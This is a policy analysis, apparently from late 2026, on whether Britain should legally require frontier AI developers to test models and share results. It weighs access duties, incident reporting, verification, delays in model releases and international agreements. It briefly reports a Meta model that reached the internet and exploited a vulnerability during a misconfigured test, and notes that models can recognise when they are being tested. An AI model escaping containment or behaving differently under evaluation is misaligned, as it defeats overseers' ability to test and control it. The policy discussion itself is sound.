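The EU Code provides much less evidence about bias. It mentions discrimination as something that could contribute to a systemic risk, but the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow the Code without measuring how often its model rejects suitable applicants from each ethnic group. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring should produce better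 evidence, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will also apply to the EU market, so they may not cover a tool sold only in Britain.

Even a generous sharing agreement would give Britain little time to review test results before release, because the AI Office itself may not receive them until release day or later. If a developer launched a model in Britain before the EU, British customers could be using it before the EU report was due. California's transparency report would still be available, because large developers must publish it when they release a frontier model to outside customers anywhere.

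The FCA would find it particularly hard to get the full EU report, because it usually has to ask the bank, which may not have a copy. A large bank could make access to the relevant parts a condition of buying the model. The developer would already have written the report for the EU, so it could not easily object that preparing one would take too long.

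## Would a legal duty to test close the gap, and at what cost?

A UK law could give regulators some of the evidence that developers now send only to authorities in the EU or California. How much they received would depend on which duty Parliament imposed, because calls for "mandatory testing" may refer to any of five different duties.

| Duty on the developer | What it produces | Who receives it | When | What it would miss |
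|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run safety tests | Test results | The developer alone | Before release | Nothing reaches a regulator |
| Give the state access to the model | The state's own test results | AISI or another official tester | Before release, if the law sets a date | Training records, internal logs and subjects the tester doesn't cover |
| Hand over existing results | The developer's own findings, including failures | A regulator | At any stage, including training | Tests that nobody ran |
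| Have safety claims independently verified | A second opinion on those claims | A regulator, if the law says so | Usually before release | Risks about which the developer claimed nothing |
| Report incidents | Accounts of harm and near misses | A regulator | After the event | Harm that nobody notices |

A duty to run tests might make models safer even if regulators never saw the results, because a developer that finds a serious fault before release has good reason to fix it.

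Access would let officials investigate for themselves, but a developer could give them too little time or the wrong version. In evidence published by the Business and Trade Committee, Charlie Maynard MP complained to Narayan in July 2026 that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. He added that AISI had only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed schedule. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. An access law would need to set a minimum testing period and require developers to give officials the version that customers will use, including any safeguards added late.

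Existing test results would be quicker to supply than new ones. They could also cover subjects that AISI does not test, such as bias, and go straight to the ICO or the FCA. But a developer that had to hand over every bad result would have a reason not to look for one. Parliament could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to run certain tests.

An independent verifier checks a developer's claims. If a developer said its model gave dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, the verifier could examine how the developer chose the conversations and who judged the answers. The verifier also needs to be free to report what it finds. In November, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A law could require the evaluator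 to send the regulator a full version, even if the public version were redacted.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah MP asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate. Anthropic was slow to find its own incidents, so the law should also require developers to search their logs for them.

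*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on which measures would reduce several types of serious risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% said the same of incident reporting and sharing security information. Almost all (98%) thought the audits were technically feasible, although they answered before models became so good at recognising tests.

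### Who has proposed what?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety in its November report. Four of them concern the information that a regulator would receive:

- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of safety claims
- no required evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory incident reporting.

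The other six are undefined limits on acceptable risk, weak controls on training and internal use, no power to halt a release, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate compensation for victims, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee praised AISI but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. It suggested that Britain might also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would give developers another reason to test, but a regulator might see the results only after something had gone wrong.

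The Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered AISI technically excellent but "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Some supporters of tighter rules don't want a new regulator. Lord Harper told the Lords in June that he opposed a single AI regulator and that existing regulators should apply a common set of principles, according to Parallel Parliament. His approach would leave the FCA in charge of banks and the MHRA in charge of medical devices, which they already understand. But someone would still need to take responsibility for risks that belong to no sector, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon.

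Some peers have focused on emergencies. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an AI "kill switch" and a power to shut down data centres during a threat to national security. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that he called the powers a "vital safety net". These powers would not give the government any information about a model. Ministers would need good information to know when to use them, and closing a British data centre would not stop a model hosted in Texas.

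Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, made the most recent call for outside testing. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that at the Doha Forum on 5 December she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers before release. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her reason: "Released models cannot be recalled." She compared the tests to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted them to cover models that anyone can download, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026). Her appeal was to developers, so it leaves open whether Parliament should make testing a legal duty.

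### What if a foreign developer refused a test?

Suppose an American developer plans to start selling a new model in Britain in four weeks. A British bank wants to use the model to assess loan applications. AISI asks to test it first, and the developer refuses.

Under current law, the refusal is legal, and neither the FCA nor the ICO can require AISI's test. Now suppose Parliament has created one of the five duties for every model sold in Britain, and a regulator can fine developers that break it or ban their sales.

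If the law only required developers to run tests, a developer could legally refuse to give AISI access. The regulator could ask whether the tests had taken place, but without a right to see the results, it would have to rely on what the developer said.

If developers had a legal duty to give access, refusing would be an offence. The regulator could fine the developer, more easily if it had an office or money in Britain, or ban sales of the model. Neither penalty would give AISI access to the model, so the threat would work only if the developer preferred four weeks of testing to losing its British customers.

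The developer might hand over its existing test results but refuse to give officials access to the model. It would already have written much of the material for the EU. The regulator could then check whether the developer had tested for bias in lending and, if the law allowed, pass the results to the FCA. If the developer refused to share its results too, its published Californian report might show which tests it had run, so the regulator could at least demand the right documents.

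Independent verification might be acceptable to both sides. If the developer distrusted AISI, or the White House wanted the model to stay in the United States, an approved American evaluator could test it there and send its conclusions to Britain. But the regulator would have to trust the evaluator, and American security rules might limit what the evaluator could share.

A duty to report incidents would give the regulator no information on release day. But if an update six months later made the model reject applicants who had recently moved house, the developer would have to report the fault once it knew. If the developer kept quiet about it and the bank reported it, the regulator could investigate why the developer had not.

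The FCA may find it easier to influence banks than developers. It could tell lenders that it expects them to obtain independent test results before using a model to decide who gets a loan. A developer that wanted British banks as customers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, but this would not help people who use the same model at home.

### Could Britain lose access to the best models?

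A developer that refused a British test might not sell its model in Britain. Reynolds, the business secretary, gave this as a reason for opposing a British testing law on 6 December. He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose the technology it needs to deal with AI's risks, according to Business Quarter.

Many British organisations buy their most capable AI from abroad, as subscriptions or cloud services, so one developer's withdrawal could affect hospitals, banks and manufacturers at once. Criminals and hostile states could still use the withdrawn model elsewhere. Smith points to a flaw that OpenAI's tools had found that week in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A country that receives such tools late may be slower to repair its software.

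The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

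| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases that came late or never, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The study lists 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only products.

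These results support part of Reynolds's argument. Companies do sometimes keep products out of Britain because of its laws, and a British testing duty would be one more law to consider. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

But the study does not show how developers would respond to a testing duty, because Britain did not have one. The nearest comparison is the EU's AI Act. The study found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Data protection law may be a greater obstacle than a testing duty, because it can restrict the data a company uses to build its model, while a duty to hand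 over test results only requires the company to report what it found.

The figures also give every delay equal weight, whether it affects a minor image feature or a model that could protect the country's power stations. Britain never waited for the highest-ranked model, which is reassuring, but many businesses need a particular product more than they need the highest-ranked one.

Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access. That is too strong, because the study behind the figure also found that delays had become less common and that none affected a public release in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation.

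Britain's access is insecure even without a testing law. In July, researchers told MPs that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, 2026). A committee report published the next day warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". Rejecting a testing duty would not have prevented the American export ban in June or the interruption to AISI's tests in September.

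Reynolds's concern is still reasonable. A country with insecure access may want to avoid giving developers another reason to leave. Developers tolerate EU rules, but that is only partly reassuring, because the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 70 million, so a developer has much more to lose by leaving the EU.

The risk also depends on what the duty requires. Giving AISI access to a model could delay its release if AISI had to start after everyone else had finished. Sending a regulator a report already written for the EU should not delay anything, though a developer that feared leaks might still object. GovAI researchers compared Britain and the EU, which have similar data protection laws. They think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A short British law that listed the required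 documents would therefore probably deter fewer developers than a broad power whose use nobody could predict.

### What about models that anyone can download?

A developer in China can publish a model's weights online without selling anything in Britain. Anyone can then download the model, copy it and run it on their own computers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects these models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to adopt, and notes that they are hard to control after release.

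British penalties would mean little to a developer with no British customers. A strict duty could also put companies that cooperate at a disadvantage. If an American developer had to wait a month for a British test and a Chinese rival did not, some customers might switch to a model whose makers had told regulators nothing. Narayan argued to MPs in July that Britain could not rely on assessing models and had to make the rest of society more resilient as well.

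AISI does not need permission to test a model it can download. It could publish a warning or tell regulators what it found, and a bank or hospital could use that evidence to decide whether to adopt the model. But AISI would not have time to test before release or access to the developer's records. A duty on the British companies that host these models or sell services built on them would address some of the remaining risks. It would not cover a criminal with a copy on a private server, which is why Metreweli wants developers to allow testing before they publish.

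### Who would do the testing?

A law can give the government a right to test models without giving it enough people to do so. AISI receives £80 million a year, while the world spends more than £2 trillion on AI, according to figures that Business Quarter attributes to Metreweli. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of that spending goes on things like chips and buildings, which AISI doesn't have to test. But AISI also pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and its best testers could work for the companies whose models they examine.

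The four companies in GovAI's study together released an average of about 47 models a year. If AISI tested each model for 20 business days, it would usually be testing about four at once. AISI's staff might manage this if they did little else, but tests for bias or medical accuracy would require different specialists.

Parliament could limit the duty to models that are much more capable than earlier ones or have new kinds of access to the outside world. The government could also charge developers for testing, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) charges companies that want to run reactors. Either change would make the workload more manageable, but the government would still have to recruit the testers.

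Private evaluators could do some of the testing. The committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, so a testing duty might help a British industry grow. But each new tester could also make mistakes or leak secrets. The security firm Irregular misconfigured a test of a Meta model, which then reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for common arrangements to protect models during outside tests, because attackers could copy a model, tamper with it or turn it into a weapon. A testing law would therefore also need security rules for the testers.

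### Would developers tell a regulator less?

A legal duty to test could leave Britain with worse information, despite stronger legal rights, if AISI could fine developers for what it found. Developers currently give AISI some things that a law might not require, such as prototypes of safeguards. The risk of fines might make them more guarded. Their lawyers could check every document before AISI saw it, and engineers might stop mentioning weaknesses that nobody had asked about.

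The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator because regulating would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. The paper recommends making AISI independent and passing a narrow law on frontier safety that leaves the technical details flexible.

Separating the tester from the regulator would help but not completely solve the problem. Developers would soon treat the two as one body if AISI reported every weakness to the regulator, but if it reported none, the regulator would be no better informed than the ICO is now. Parliament could instead require AISI to tell the regulator about serious risks to the public, and give developers a fixed period to fix lesser faults before AISI reported them.

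The objection also assumes that developers are very open now, which is hard for outsiders to check. The drug company GSK kept important Seroxat results from the MHRA for years. A legal duty matters more for developers with bad results, since those with good ones will probably share them anyway. Penalties for hiding results may be worth having even if they make the informal conversations less friendly.

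### Would small firms pay for it?

A large developer can absorb the cost of a £1 million evaluation, but the same bill could ruin a start-up or lead it to build its product elsewhere. Large companies might welcome expensive rules if they kept smaller competitors out.

A size threshold like California's would avoid much of this, because a British start-up that adapts someone else's model would fall well below it. But the makers of most specialised recruitment tools would also fall below it, including any that had never tested their tool for accuracy. Parliament would have to cover those tools through a separate duty based on their use, or leave them to existing law.

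The lack of a duty also costs small firms money. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks. Suppose 500 small firms can't see a developer's own tests, so each spends £4,000 checking the same model for the same faults. Together they spend £2 million. If the developer had to share its results, each firm could concentrate on testing the model for its own planned use.

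### Is an international agreement a better answer?

The government's preferred alternative is the Manchester Compact, a proposed G20 agreement that Burnham wants to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Because the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, the agreement could commit the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based to the same expectations. Developers could not then avoid them by leaving Britain, and Britain would not have to threaten developers on its own.

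In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies similar to AISI. If these bodies accepted each other's results, a developer might need one thorough test instead of several hurried ones. Some developers may also want mandatory testing. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed.

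Agreement could still take a long time. The G20 usually works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States would have to accept independent checks on its companies only months after asking two of them to withhold models from AISI. China would have to accept checks on models that it allows companies to give away. The result might be another voluntary promise like those at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

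AISI's advice suggests that waiting has risks. In a letter of 29 November, which Burnham read to MPs, it said AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was uncertain. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

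The government has not ruled out acting sooner. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a September letter that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish. Parliament could introduce the duties in stages, first requiring developers to report incidents and send regulators the test results they already have, which should cause few delays. It could delay compulsory access until other countries had agreed to require it too, but access would depend on developers' goodwill until then.
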